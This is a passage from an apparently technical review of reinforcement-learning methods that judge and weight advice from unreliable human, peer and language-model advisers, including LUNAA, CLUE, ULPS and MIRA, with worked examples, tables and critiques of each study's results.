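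When the suggestions in the bad cell were picked at random from the three wrong actions, LUNAA with consistency and retrospective optimality learned significantly faster than both the schedule and the baseline. When the adviser always suggested "up" in that cell, the same version of LUNAA did no better than the schedule (p = 0.605), and both were significantly slower than the baseline, even though the advice was correct in every other cell.

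Retrospective optimality should detect this error, though consistency can't. It probably failed partly because a wrong step that the learner later undoes lowers the total reward by about two points on a scale of about 200. The published pseudocode also has a flaw that would make the problem worse. The learner records each suggestion before deciding whether to follow it, then credits every recorded suggestion with the total reward at the end of the episode. For example, if the learner rejects "up" and reaches the goal by going right, "up" still gets the credit.

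Scherf and colleagues then added simulated signs of hesitation. The adviser seemed certain when right and uncertain when wrong, with a 5% chance in either case that the sign was misleading. With this third score, LUNAA learned significantly faster than all the others, even when the adviser's error was the stubborn one. This is unsurprising, since the added signs in effect identified bad advice 95% of the time.

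The experiments that varied the error rate are more informative. When the adviser seemed uncertain about half of the correct suggestions, the learner still learned faster than the baseline, but when the adviser seemed certain about half of the wrong ones, the learner learned more slowly. In this small grid, rejecting half the good advice did less harm than accepting half the bad advice. The adviser repeated the good advice for 20 episodes, so a learner that rejected it half the time still followed it often. If the learner visited a state only once or twice, it would have fewer chances to follow good advice about that state.

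### Whether people hesitate when they are wrong

To find out how real advisers behave, Scherf and colleagues had 28 people help a robot arm sort objects by weight. In the first two parts, as in the earlier robot study, the objects' colours misled people about which box to use but not about how to pick them up.

In the first part, nobody told the participants whether the robot had sorted correctly. They suggested the box slightly faster than they gave other suggestions, with a median time of 1.60 seconds versus 1.81. They were confident in this wrong suggestion, so response time would have made their bad advice look better than their good advice. In the second part, they learned the result after each episode, and their box suggestions became significantly slower than the rest.

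In the third part, participants knew that weight mattered and could see what was inside the objects, such as feathers or stones, but some objects had unfamiliar contents. Participants took a median of 2.56 seconds to make suggestions for these, compared with 1.17 seconds for familiar objects. Their doubt was visible, but the certainty score that LUNAA derived from it was a weak signal. The median score for unfamiliar objects was 0.83, so a learner relying on this score alone would reject the suggestion only 17% of the time. Facial movement was even less useful. It did not clearly separate certain from uncertain suggestions, and the software handled beards so badly that the researchers had to exclude seven participants.

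Scherf and colleagues replayed the advice from the first two parts to a learner that used only consistency and retrospective optimality. It learned significantly faster than learners with the time schedule or no advice. Its median on their measure of learning time was 4.6, compared with 5.3 for the schedule. The consistency score could detect the wrong advice here because the people sorted by colour, while the learner's states recorded only weight. In the state "holding a heavy object", the learner would have received suggestions for both boxes, depending on the object's colour, so advice that was consistent to the people was inconsistent to the learner. The result may therefore not mean that these scores can handle stubborn error, which had defeated them in the grid.

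A later study, *Are You Sure?* (Scherf, Gasche and colleagues, 2024), asked 27 people questions such as which of two fruits is heavier, and had them rate their certainty after each answer. A program then predicted these ratings from video, voice and response time. It was right 72.5% of the time, slightly more often than human observers (69.6%). With response time alone it was right 71.3% of the time, so video and voice added little on average.

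Face, gaze, head movement and voice added a lot for some people. For one participant, response time alone predicted certainty 63% of the time, while these four signals together reached 83%. For another, response time reached 89% and the face alone was worse than chance. A learner would therefore need experience with a particular adviser before it could judge that adviser's certainty from these signals. The program also scaled each person's measurements by the lowest and highest values from all their answers, which a learner would not have in the first episode, when it needs this evidence most. The program predicted how certain people felt, so someone who confidently sorted by the wrong rule would count as certain.

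### Self-confidence that depends on the state

Koert, Kempf and colleagues (2025) describe LUNAA-TIP, a successor to LUNAA, in *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des vom BMFTR geförderten Vorhabens*, the final report on the German project that produced LUNAA. They submitted the full experiments to *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2024.

The main change in LUNAA-TIP is that the learner estimates how sure it is of its own policy in each state, whereas self-confidence in LUNAA rose with time and was the same in every state. The researchers compared five ways of making this estimate. The change should fix the problem that LUNAA's schedule creates for good advice. A learner that first reaches a state late in training knows little about it, so its self-confidence there is low and it can still listen to the adviser. LUNAA-TIP also replaces the simple measures of hesitation with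 a detector that combines several signals.

In a simulated grid with partly bad suggestions, the new version learned faster than LUNAA, which had itself beaten methods with one level of trust for all states. In robot experiments, 26 people gave suggestions that were partly wrong because they couldn't see the situation clearly. The detector was useful for identifying unreliable advice, and the learner coped better with wrong advice than one whose self-confidence was the same in every state. Koert and colleagues report which methods did better but not by how much, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the detector and how much from the new self-confidence.

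Perceptual doubt is also easier to detect, because people who can't see properly usually know it, unlike people who have misunderstood the task.

### Agreement with policies learned from reward

Instead of comparing advice with the results of episodes, a learner can compare it with policies it has learned from reward. Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, has the learner develop many policies from reward alone and keep the best N. It learns one more policy from the person's "right" and "wrong" labels. The weight on the person's feedback is then the average agreement between that policy and the N others, with better policies counting for more:

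weight = Σ (performance × agreement) / Σ performance

Suppose the learner has three policies for the video game Tetris, which clear 100, 80 and 20 lines per game. The person's policy chooses the same action as these policies 90%, 70% and 10% of the time, respectively. The weight is the average of these percentages, with each policy counted in proportion to the lines it clears, which gives (90 + 56 + 2) / 200 = 0.74. The learner recalculates the weight during training, so it can respond if the person gets tired or bored.

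Sridharan tested the method with four people who knew little about the games, averaging over 20 trials. In Tetris, they gave about two labels per game. The learner cleared significantly more lines than one without feedback, and more than one whose weight on feedback decreased over time. In simulated keep-away soccer, the participants deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten, and the learner beat the baseline. This is a mild test, because advice that is right 90% of the time is valuable even to a learner that treats all of it as correct. Sridharan did not test an adviser who was mostly wrong.

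Sridharan's method can't recognise a good strategy that none of the N policies has discovered, because agreement with the advice is low and so is the weight. REPaIR can accept such advice after one successful episode, because it bases trust on the reward rather than on what the learner already prefers. Sridharan's weight is also a single number for the whole task, so it can't separate good advice in one situation from bad advice in another. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also point out the practical drawback that the learner has to store N + 1 policies.

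### Filtering labels without any reward

REPaIR and LUNAA use the environment's reward to judge advice, so they need that reward to be correct. Sridharan's method allows for an unreliable reward but still learns from it. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) studies a learner that receives no reward and learns only from "right" and "wrong" labels, some of them false. In place of rewards, the learner gets a small starting set of labels known to be correct.

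A neural network classifier learns from this set to predict the label for any action in any state. The learner then collects noisy labels, processes them in batches, and measures how far the classifier's prediction is from each label. If 30% of labels are known to be wrong, the learner keeps the 70% that fit the classifier best. It also reverses some of the worst-fitting labels, since there are only two possible labels and the opposite of a false one is true. The kept and reversed labels then train both the policy and the classifier, so that the classifier continues to learn as the learner reaches new states.

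Li and colleagues used a scripted teacher and three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and finding a key to open a door. With a limited number of labels, an unfiltered learner did much worse as the error rate rose, and could lose skills it had already learned. The filtered learner beat the unfiltered one with up to 40% of the labels wrong, but it did clearly better at 30% than at 40%. At 40%, its pole-balancing results were unstable and it no longer reached the score that counts as a successful landing.

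The starting set can be small. In the pole task with 30% false labels, a starting set of 25 correct labels was enough when the classifier kept learning, and the share of labels reaching the policy that were correct rose from 70% to about 95%. Without further training, the classifier got worse as the learner moved into states unlike those in the starting set. The learner still did well when 10% or 20% of the starting set's labels were wrong, but its performance fell at 30%.

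With unlimited labels, even the unfiltered learner eventually coped with 40% of labels being wrong on the pole task, because correct labels outnumbered wrong ones everywhere. The filter mainly reduces the number of labels needed, which matters when a person has to provide them.

These results depend on the errors being random. Li and colleagues assume that every label has the same chance of being false and that the designer knows this chance. If the adviser is wrong throughout one region of the task, the false labels are consistent, so the classifier can learn them as easily as true ones. Only correct starting labels from that region could expose the error, but the designer would already have to know where the adviser is wrong to know where to collect them.

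## Choosing among several advisers

A learner with only one adviser cannot tell from the advice alone that the adviser is always wrong about one part of a task. A second adviser can expose the error. If only one action is best and the two advisers recommend different actions, at least one of them is wrong, and the learner knows this before it receives any reward.

Suppose two advisers each name the best of the cup robot's five actions 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the other four. They agree 65% of the time, and when they agree they are right 98% of the time. When they disagree, each has only a 46% chance of being right, so the learner knows which advice to test first. (If two actions are equally good, a disagreement may be a false alarm.)

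### Votes and shared errors

A learner with three advisers can take a majority vote. Suppose each adviser answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Now suppose half of each adviser's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that all three share. In 10% of states they are all wrong, and in the rest each errs independently one time in nine. Each adviser is still right 80% of the time, but the majority vote is right only 86.9% of the time. If they share all their mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single adviser.

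| Errors | Three advisers | Very many advisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 89.6% | 100% |
| Half shared | 86.9% | 90% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% |

A majority vote can do worse than its members. Suppose that two of three advisers are wrong in 30% of states, with each equally often the one who is right, and that all three are right in the other states. Each adviser is then right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the vote's error rate is never more than twice the average member's.

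Language models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Picking better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

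### Weighting the votes

Yamagata and colleagues multiply the odds from each adviser's labels, using a separate consistency C for each, whereas a plain vote treats good and poor advisers alike. Suppose an adviser with C = 0.9 labels an action "right" and two advisers with C = 0.6 label it "wrong". The majority is against the action, but the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 in its favour. The Pac-Man test with eight advisers used this rule. The rule assumes that advisers' errors are independent, so a misunderstanding shared by five advisers counts five times, just as a single adviser's repeated mistake is counted each time in policy shaping.

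Yamagata and colleagues estimate each adviser's C from the rewards the learner receives. Hosseini and colleagues study a learner that has no reward to check advice against. They point out that if the reward it learns starts to converge on the opposite of the true one, the learner will mistake reliable advisers for opposed ones and vice versa.

### CLUE

*Should I Trust You?*, by Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, describes CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts), an algorithm for one-step decisions. The learner sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the next state is unrelated to the last. In the paper's example, a care robot must decide, from what it sees and hears, whether to call for help, dispense medicine or help the patient walk. The learner can judge each action directly from its reward, so it doesn't have to deal with rewards that arrive many steps after the advice.

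After each decision, any adviser may name the best action for the state that has just come up. The learner checks whether that action has the highest Q-value in its own table. If x of an adviser's n suggestions have passed this check, the learner estimates the adviser's reliability as (x + 1) / (n + 2). This estimate starts at 0.5 and is 0.75 after eight of ten suggestions have passed.

When the state comes up again, the learner combines the stored advice using Bayes' rule. With eight actions, an adviser of reliability ρ names the best one with probability ρ and each of the other seven with probability (1 − ρ) / 7. If an adviser with ρ = 0.9 names action A and two advisers with ρ = 0.6 name action B, the relative weights are 63 for A, about 110 for B and 1 for each of the other six actions. B therefore has a 62% chance of being best, and A has a 35% chance.

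With the same three reliabilities, the single good adviser outweighed the two weaker ones when the advice was "right" or "wrong". Here the two weaker advisers outweigh the good one, because two advisers making independent mistakes would rarely pick the same one of seven wrong actions. If the second weak adviser is only repeating the first, their agreement adds no evidence, and A's chance of being right is actually 79%.

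The later paper *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making* adds the division by seven, which the first paper's formula leaves out. Without it, an adviser who is right half the time would have no influence, even though such an adviser is very informative when there are eight actions.

The learner takes the favourite action with a probability equal to the estimated chance that this action is best, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary ε-greedy learner. If that chance is below 0.25, the learner ignores the advice.

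Love and colleagues tested CLUE in 100 randomly generated environments, each with 1,024 states and eight actions, over 80,000 decisions. Each simulated adviser spoke only when the learner had been doing badly and some time had passed since the adviser's last advice. They compared CLUE with a baseline learner and a "naive" learner that obeyed all advice, picking an adviser at random when several had spoken.

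With one perfect adviser, the naive learner was fastest, followed by CLUE and then the baseline. With one adviser who was always wrong, the naive learner never reached the optimal policy, while CLUE did almost exactly as well as the baseline. The third test used seven advisers, with reliabilities from 0 to 1 and an average of 0.5. CLUE learned faster from these seven than from the single perfect adviser, and about as fast as the naive learner had with that adviser. Part of the gain came from having seven times as many advisers, since more advice also means better estimates of reliability.

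| True reliability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final estimate | 0.114 | 0.184 | 0.291 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.750 | 0.820 |

The estimates rank the advisers correctly but are too close to the middle, probably because the learner judged early advice with an untrained Q-table and a simple count gives those judgments as much weight as later ones. The later version of CLUE gives recent judgments more weight. It also consults advisers only when exploring, so that the learner can outperform them.

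Like the methods that estimate one C per adviser, CLUE assumes that an adviser is equally likely to be right in every state. Love and colleagues note that this assumption fails for nurses and orderlies who know different parts of the job, and for a saboteur who misleads only when a lot is at stake.

### A vote among ten teachers

Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, study multi-step tasks. The first time the learner reaches a state, it asks all the teachers for an action and stores the majority's choice. The stored choices form a "grand teacher". Training runs in rounds, and the weight on the grand teacher halves each round, from 0.5 in the first to about 0.001 in the tenth. The rest of the weight goes to the learner's own policy, which comes from an existing algorithm, REGAL.C.

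Their theorem says that, with high probability, the learner's regret is at most of the order of REGAL.C's own limit multiplied by

1 − β + ρβ

where β is the weight on the grand teacher and ρ is the grand teacher's regret divided by REGAL.C's. At β = 0.5, a perfect teacher (ρ = 0) halves the limit, and a teacher with three times the learner's regret doubles it. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and no permanent mistakes, meaning the learner can always get back to the states that matter. The designer must also know a limit on how much the starting state can affect the total reward.

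This result is weaker than it looks. In the proof, β is the smallest weight in any round, which is about 0.001 under the schedule used in the experiments, so even a perfect teacher lowers the upper limit on regret by only a tenth of a percent. The proof also has a gap for teachers worse than the learner, where it needs a lower limit on the regret from the learner's own policy but uses an upper one. Even without that gap, an upper limit on regret can't show that bad teachers hurt the learner.

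In experiments on three small tasks, a learner with ten perfect teachers matched the optimal policy from the start. With teachers who suggested random actions or the worst actions, the learner did worse than REGAL.C alone, though it still eventually learned to act optimally. Each panel had only one kind of teacher, so the experiments did not test whether voting can separate good advice from bad.

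Zhan and colleagues also define *negative transfer*, meaning that advice from another task leaves the learner worse off. Their condition includes the teacher's reward on its old task, but that term appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition only requires that the teacher's policy earn less on the new task than the learner's own. To check it, a designer has to run the teacher's policy on the new task, which they admit usually takes a lot of resources. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) does this in the video game Pommerman, testing each of four advisers before training and using the results to set how heavily the learner relies on each one at first.

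### Malicious peers

Advisers can also be other learners. Nunes and Oliveira (2002), in *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*, warned that in this setting bad advice or blind reliance on it can hinder learning, "sometimes beyond recovery". Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, trained groups of learners that all started with no knowledge. Each learner worked in its own copy of the task, asked every peer to suggest an action, and chose among those suggestions and its own idea, favouring the peers it trusted most.

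Derstroff and colleagues treat the choice of peer as a *bandit problem*, in which a player must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The learner has to keep trying peers it is unsure of, and recent results should count for more because the peers are still learning. The simplest way to judge a suggestion is by the learner's own Q-value for the action. The researchers note that this can make a learner reject an expert early in training, when its own Q-values are still poor. They therefore also give each peer a score, based on the reward the learner gets after following that peer's advice plus the value the learner assigns to the resulting state. A third score works the same way, but all the learners share it.

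In the test with a hostile peer, learners were rewarded only for reaching a goal at the edge of a room. One peer always suggested moving away from the goal, and following its advice brought no immediate penalty. The learners came to ignore this peer and still did better than a learner training alone. Learners can't use the scores to identify such a peer until they have some idea where the reward is, so they have to reach the goal a few times despite the bad advice.

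Trust added little when peers were honest. Across four simulated robots, on a scale of 0 to 100, learners training alone averaged 59.7, learners that picked a suggestion at random averaged 65.0, and the versions with trust averaged between 62.6 and 68.2.

A peer that always gives wrong advice is the easiest kind to detect. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) studies a malicious expert in a system that lowers an expert's weight after each mistake, and finds cases where the expert gains much more by lying than it loses in credibility. Another defence is to limit how much any one adviser can change the outcome. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier work in which Ye and colleagues did this for learners with lying peers, using differential privacy, a technique that hides any single person's contribution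 to a result.

In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), three language models answer exam questions together and learn whom to communicate with. Making one of them give wrong answers on purpose lowered accuracy by 2.86 points, from 92.86% to 90.00%, while other ways of organising the group lost 8.57 to 10 points. These figures are all multiples of one seventieth, so the test probably had 70 questions, and the gap between those drops is four or five answers.

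### Do learners prefer low-reward teachers?

*Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, by Maher Mesto and Francisco Cruz, reports that learners overwhelmingly choose the teacher with the lowest rewards. It describes two experiments on a 10 × 10 grid.

In the first, the goal moved every ten episodes, cycling through five positions, and each of five teachers was an expert on one of them. The learner always consulted the teacher whose goal was nearest to the current one, so it didn't have to work out whom to trust. Each teacher answered with a set probability (availability). When it answered, it named the best action with another set probability (accuracy) and otherwise named the worst. The learner followed every suggestion. Mesto and Cruz tried five levels of availability and five of accuracy, with 50 runs of 1,000 episodes for each of the 25 combinations.

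| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No teachers | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

They conclude that learning fails when either setting is below about 0.6. For accuracy, the design explains a threshold near there. Wrong suggestions are the worst action, which on a grid usually takes the learner one cell further from the goal, so each suggestion gains 2 × accuracy − 1 cells on average. This is +0.2 at an accuracy of 0.6 and −0.2 at 0.4, and they tested nothing in between. If wrong suggestions were random, the break-even accuracy in a cell diagonal to the goal would be 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the 0.6 threshold doesn't apply to advisers who make ordinary mistakes.

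The second experiment had a fixed goal and five teachers who had learned with different rewards:

| Teacher | Reward at goal | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High reward | +100 | −0.1 |
| Low penalty | +10 | −0.01 |
| Balanced | +10 | −0.1 |
| High penalty | +10 | −1.0 |
| Conservative | +5 | −0.05 |

The learner consulted the teacher with the highest total past reward. It chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.49% of the time. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as risk aversion, in which learners value consistency over high rewards, and suggest that it could be a safeguard in robots.

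The selection rule is a simpler explanation for much of it. The rule compares total rewards, which grow with use. A teacher that has earned 4 points on each of 100 occasions has 400, while one that has earned 9 on each of 10 occasions has 90, so the learner keeps choosing the worse one. Once a teacher is ahead and its advice keeps earning positive rewards, the learner never tries the others again. Mesto and Cruz partly grant this, writing that the rule makes the choice sensitive to step penalties during early failures and that an early lead then reinforces itself.

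Their explanation still doesn't account for the winner. The low-penalty teacher has a smaller step penalty and a larger goal reward than the conservative one, so any route scores higher under its own rewards, whether or not the learner succeeds. The penalty for running out of time might change this, but the paper doesn't give separate figures for it. The teachers also trained from different starting cells and with different amounts of exploration. If the paper lists these settings in the same order as the teachers, the conservative teacher explored the most and may have learned more of the grid.

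The paper also does not report the learner's own reward in this experiment, so the preference could have helped or hurt. A fairer test would score each teacher by the average reward the learner itself gets from that teacher's advice, and make the learner occasionally return to neglected teachers, as the bandit approach does.

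## Language models as advisers: weighting advice by their uncertainty

Language models are now common advisers. Typically, a model trained on large amounts of text suggests actions, plans or whole policies to a much smaller learner, which learns by trial and error. The model can supply facts, such as that a locked door needs a key, that the learner might take thousands of episodes to discover. But different language models often make the same mistakes, and a single model tends to repeat its own when asked again.

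People's mistakes often come from tiredness or slow reactions, like the late keypresses of the Mountain Car students. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, note that repeated calls to a language model with the same prompt tend to reproduce one error instead of behaving like independent draws. A learner sends the same prompt each time it returns to a state, so the model's errors are mostly systematic, and it words a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

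Language models give wrong advice fairly often. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, checked 30 hints that a model gave to a learner in a simulated room. The hints matched the optimal action 73% of the time, and in about a quarter of cases the model had misread the map.

LUNAA treated a person's hesitation as a sign of doubt, whereas researchers judge a language model's uncertainty by how widely it spreads its probability over the possible answers.

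### An entropy gate, step by step

*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ULPS, which builds on *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024). Both papers use a small grid where the learner must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. The learner's five actions are turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up and open.

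The adviser is BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers trained it further to copy a program that knows the best action. At each step, software describes the state in words, including the positions of the learner, key and door, and BERT returns a probability for each action.

ULPS asks BERT eight times per step with *dropout* left on. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units, here 10%, so each pass uses a slightly different network. ULPS averages the eight sets of probabilities and computes their entropy:

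H = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a)

H is 0 if one action has all the probability and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five are equally likely. After rescaling H to run from 0 to 1, ULPS blends the two policies:

P(a) = (1 − H) · P_adviser(a) + H · P_learner(a)

The learner draws its action from P and learns from the result.

Suppose each pass gives one action a probability of 0.92 and each of the others 0.02. The learner has started to find that turning right works here, so its own policy gives that action 0.6 and each of the others 0.1.

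| | All eight passes favour "forward" | Six favour "forward", two "right" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's average for "forward" | 0.92 | 0.695 |
| Rescaled entropy | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Weight on the adviser | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Chance of moving forward | 72% | 39% |
| Chance of turning right | 16% | 43% |

The learner follows its own preference when the passes disagree and mostly follows the adviser when the passes agree, even though its experience is the same in both cases.

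Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities, so a learner never takes an action it has ruled out. A blend adds them, so the learner may still take that action. In the first column, for example, a learner that gave "forward" a probability of zero would still move forward 70% of the time.

### Results with the key and the door

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained each learner for 3,040 episodes and measured the area under its reward curve. The area was 938 without advice, 2,978 when the adviser's weight fell steadily from 1 to 0, and 4,319 with the entropy gate. Turning dropout off reduced the entropy gate's area to 4,240, a drop of less than 2% that could be chance, since they used only one random seed.

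ULPS used a more accurate version of BERT, which agreed with a path-planning program 99.17% of the time. The learners trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, again with one seed. The table shows how many of these training episodes ended at the goal.

| Method | 4×4 grid | 8×8 grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ULPS | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Same adviser, no dropout | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Adviser's weight fades steadily | 74.9% | 0.1% |
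| No adviser | 5.9% | 0.0% |

These numbers show little about coping with bad advice, because there was almost none. They may not show much about learning either. ULPS won 999 of its first 1,000 episodes on the small grid, so BERT was probably solving the task from the start. Bhatta and colleagues don't report how BERT performs alone, or how the learner performs after BERT is removed.

The fading baseline's result on the larger grid is also suspicious. This learner starts by giving BERT full control, and BERT's advice was good enough for ULPS to win nearly every episode, so the learner should have won many of its early episodes. It won once in 1,000 episodes, so there may have been a fault in that run.

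Both papers report how well the adviser's confidence matched its accuracy. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of suggestions with similar confidence. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both.

| Adviser | Calibration error | Brier score |
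| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, no dropout | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, dropout | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| ULPS, no dropout | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| ULPS | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The calibration errors are hard to interpret because, in the rows from Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, confidence means 1 minus the entropy, which is not a probability of being right. An adviser that gives one action a probability of 0.92 and is right 92% of the time is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but its confidence on this scale is 0.76, so its calibration error would be 0.16. For ULPS, if the adviser really was right 99% of the time in the states behind these figures, an error of 0.20 must mean it was underconfident.

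### When the model is confidently wrong

Low entropy means that the dropout passes give similar predictions, but those predictions can still be wrong. The passes all come from one trained network, so if BERT has learned something false, most of them will reflect the same error.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison show an example in which BERT, without dropout, advised the learner to walk forward into a wall, and its entropy was only 23%. At that entropy, the learner's own policy chooses the action 23% of the time. Walking into a wall doesn't change the state, so the prompt and the advice stay the same. Even if the learner's own policy would turn, it would take about four steps on average before that policy chose the action. At an entropy of 5%, it would take about 20 of the 50 steps that ULPS allows.

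Training the learner doesn't fix this, because BERT doesn't change and its weight in that state stays the same from the first episode to the last. Even if the learner's policy becomes perfect, its action may still not be chosen.

With dropout, 80% of BERT's wrong suggestions had an entropy above one half. The other 20% left BERT with most of the control. BERT was right about 90% of the time, so these were only roughly 2% of all suggestions, but the learner meets the same ones every time it returns to those states.

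The gate also underuses good advice. Suppose "forward" is correct in the second column of the earlier table, and the learner is untrained, so it picks each action 20% of the time. Following BERT's probabilities would be right 69.5% of the time, but the blend is right only 44% of the time. The gate gives the learner more weight when the adviser is unsure, without checking whether the learner is more reliable.

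### Letting the learner's own estimates overrule the advice

A learner can use its own experience to judge advice if the advice is part of what it observes. Jain and Grossmann gave the learner the language model's latest hint as an extra input, plus a flag showing whether there was a hint. The learner can then find out from reward which hints are worth following, without an estimate of the model's confidence.

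They tested this on three tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. The figures are success rates after training, with a hint every five steps.

| Task | No hints | Model's hints | Perfect hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object by location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

On the door task, perfect hints added 22 points and the model's hints added less than one. The model's bad hints didn't harm the learner, but the good ones barely helped. The gain on the hardest task was larger, but it shrank to 1.7 points with a hint every ten steps and to 3.2 when the learner also received the instruction text.

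*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) stores a language model's suggestions in a memory graph. Before training, the model supplies subgoals and short sequences of actions, and the graph links each sequence to its goal. During training, the learner's own better attempts replace stored ones, and the method removes entries the learner hasn't used for a while. The learner queries the model again only when the memory has given no useful guidance for several episodes.

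A *screening unit* checks the new answers, either by averaging the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote or by sampling several answers and looking for a majority. It discards answers that score too low. Nourzad and Joe-Wong acknowledge that some high-confidence errors get through, so MIRA also guards against them in how it uses the advice.

Many learners improve their policy using the *advantage* of an action, A, which is how much better the action turned out than the learner expected from that state. MIRA adds a bonus U when a step resembles a stored sequence:

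shaped advantage = η · A + ξ · U

U is larger for closer matches, more relevant goals, more confident suggestions and higher estimated rewards. Over training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0.

Suppose η is 0.8, ξ is 0.4, and the adviser suggests a bad step with U = 0.36. At first the learner sees no difference between actions, so A is 0 and the shaped advantage is 0.144, which makes the learner more likely to repeat the step. If it later finds that the step is very bad, with A = −0.5, the shaped advantage is −0.256 and the learner becomes less likely to repeat the step, even before ξ has faded. But if the step is only slightly bad, with A = −0.1, the shaped advantage is still +0.064, and the learner keeps repeating the mistake until ξ falls further.

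On a key-and-door task with distracting objects, MIRA reached about the same final reward as LLM4Teach, which trains the learner to imitate a language model. MIRA used about 30 queries, while LLM4Teach used more than 500.

The test with unreliable advice was mild. Late in training, the researchers switched to a model that had given a poor answer in a trial prompt, and turned screening off. Learning slowed and the final reward fell slightly. By then ξ was small and the learner had a good memory, so bad advice could do little damage.

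Using a different model from the start mattered much more. Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, recommended checking the door after every pickup, and the learner it advised performed poorly. Screening wouldn't catch this habit, because a model that gives the same bad advice every time passes an agreement test. MIRA also screens only the answers it gets during training.

*Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) describes a simpler version without a confidence score, where the shaped advantage is A + ξU. On unseen layouts of a key-and-door task, this version succeeded 95.3% of the time and LLM4Teach succeeded 97.0% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

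They argue that U becomes negligible as the learner's estimates improve, even if ξ doesn't fall to zero as it does in MIRA. This doesn't follow, because an action that is 0.05 worse than the best one but has a bonus of 0.1 keeps a positive shaped advantage however accurate the estimates are. MIRA removes this error from the final policy by reducing ξ to zero.

### Pricing advice before asking and checking it before acting

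Shihab and colleagues have the learner decide separately whether to ask a language model for advice and whether to follow it. Before asking, the learner predicts the answers the model might give, including one it can't parse, and works out what it would do after each. It averages the value of those outcomes and subtracts the value of acting without advice. It asks only if the result, minus a margin for error, is at least the price of a call.

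When the answer arrives, it has to pass a *certificate*. The learner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action, and it accepts the advised action only if

lower bound of the advised action ≥ highest upper bound of any action − ε

where ε is a tolerance. The learner's average estimate for the action must also be at least as high as for its own choice.

This certificate is strict because the highest upper bound is at least the advised action's own, so it accepts an action only if the gap between that action's two bounds is at most ε. If ε is 0.25 and the action's bounds are 0.3 and 0.6, the certificate rejects it, even if every other action looks worse. The learner can therefore follow advice only about actions whose values it already knows fairly precisely, which excludes most unverified advice.

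They tested the method on two BabyAI tasks with Qwen2.5 models as advisers, over 20 seeds and 60 episodes. The table gives the results with the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter adviser.

| Method | Reward, go to an object | Calls | Reward, go to a nearby object | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when the learner is uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
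| Priced and certified advice | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking the adviser was significantly worse than never asking on both tasks, because its poor suggestions overrode an improving policy. The new method beat never asking by 0.029 ± 0.016 on the first task but did not differ significantly from it on the second. An adviser with 7 billion parameters gave nearly the same results.

Shihab and colleagues report that spending the same number of calls at the start of training did as well as the elaborate rule, so the gain came from asking for a little advice early in training rather than from choosing the right moments. By the end of a 500-episode run, the advantage had shrunk to a non-significant 0.016.

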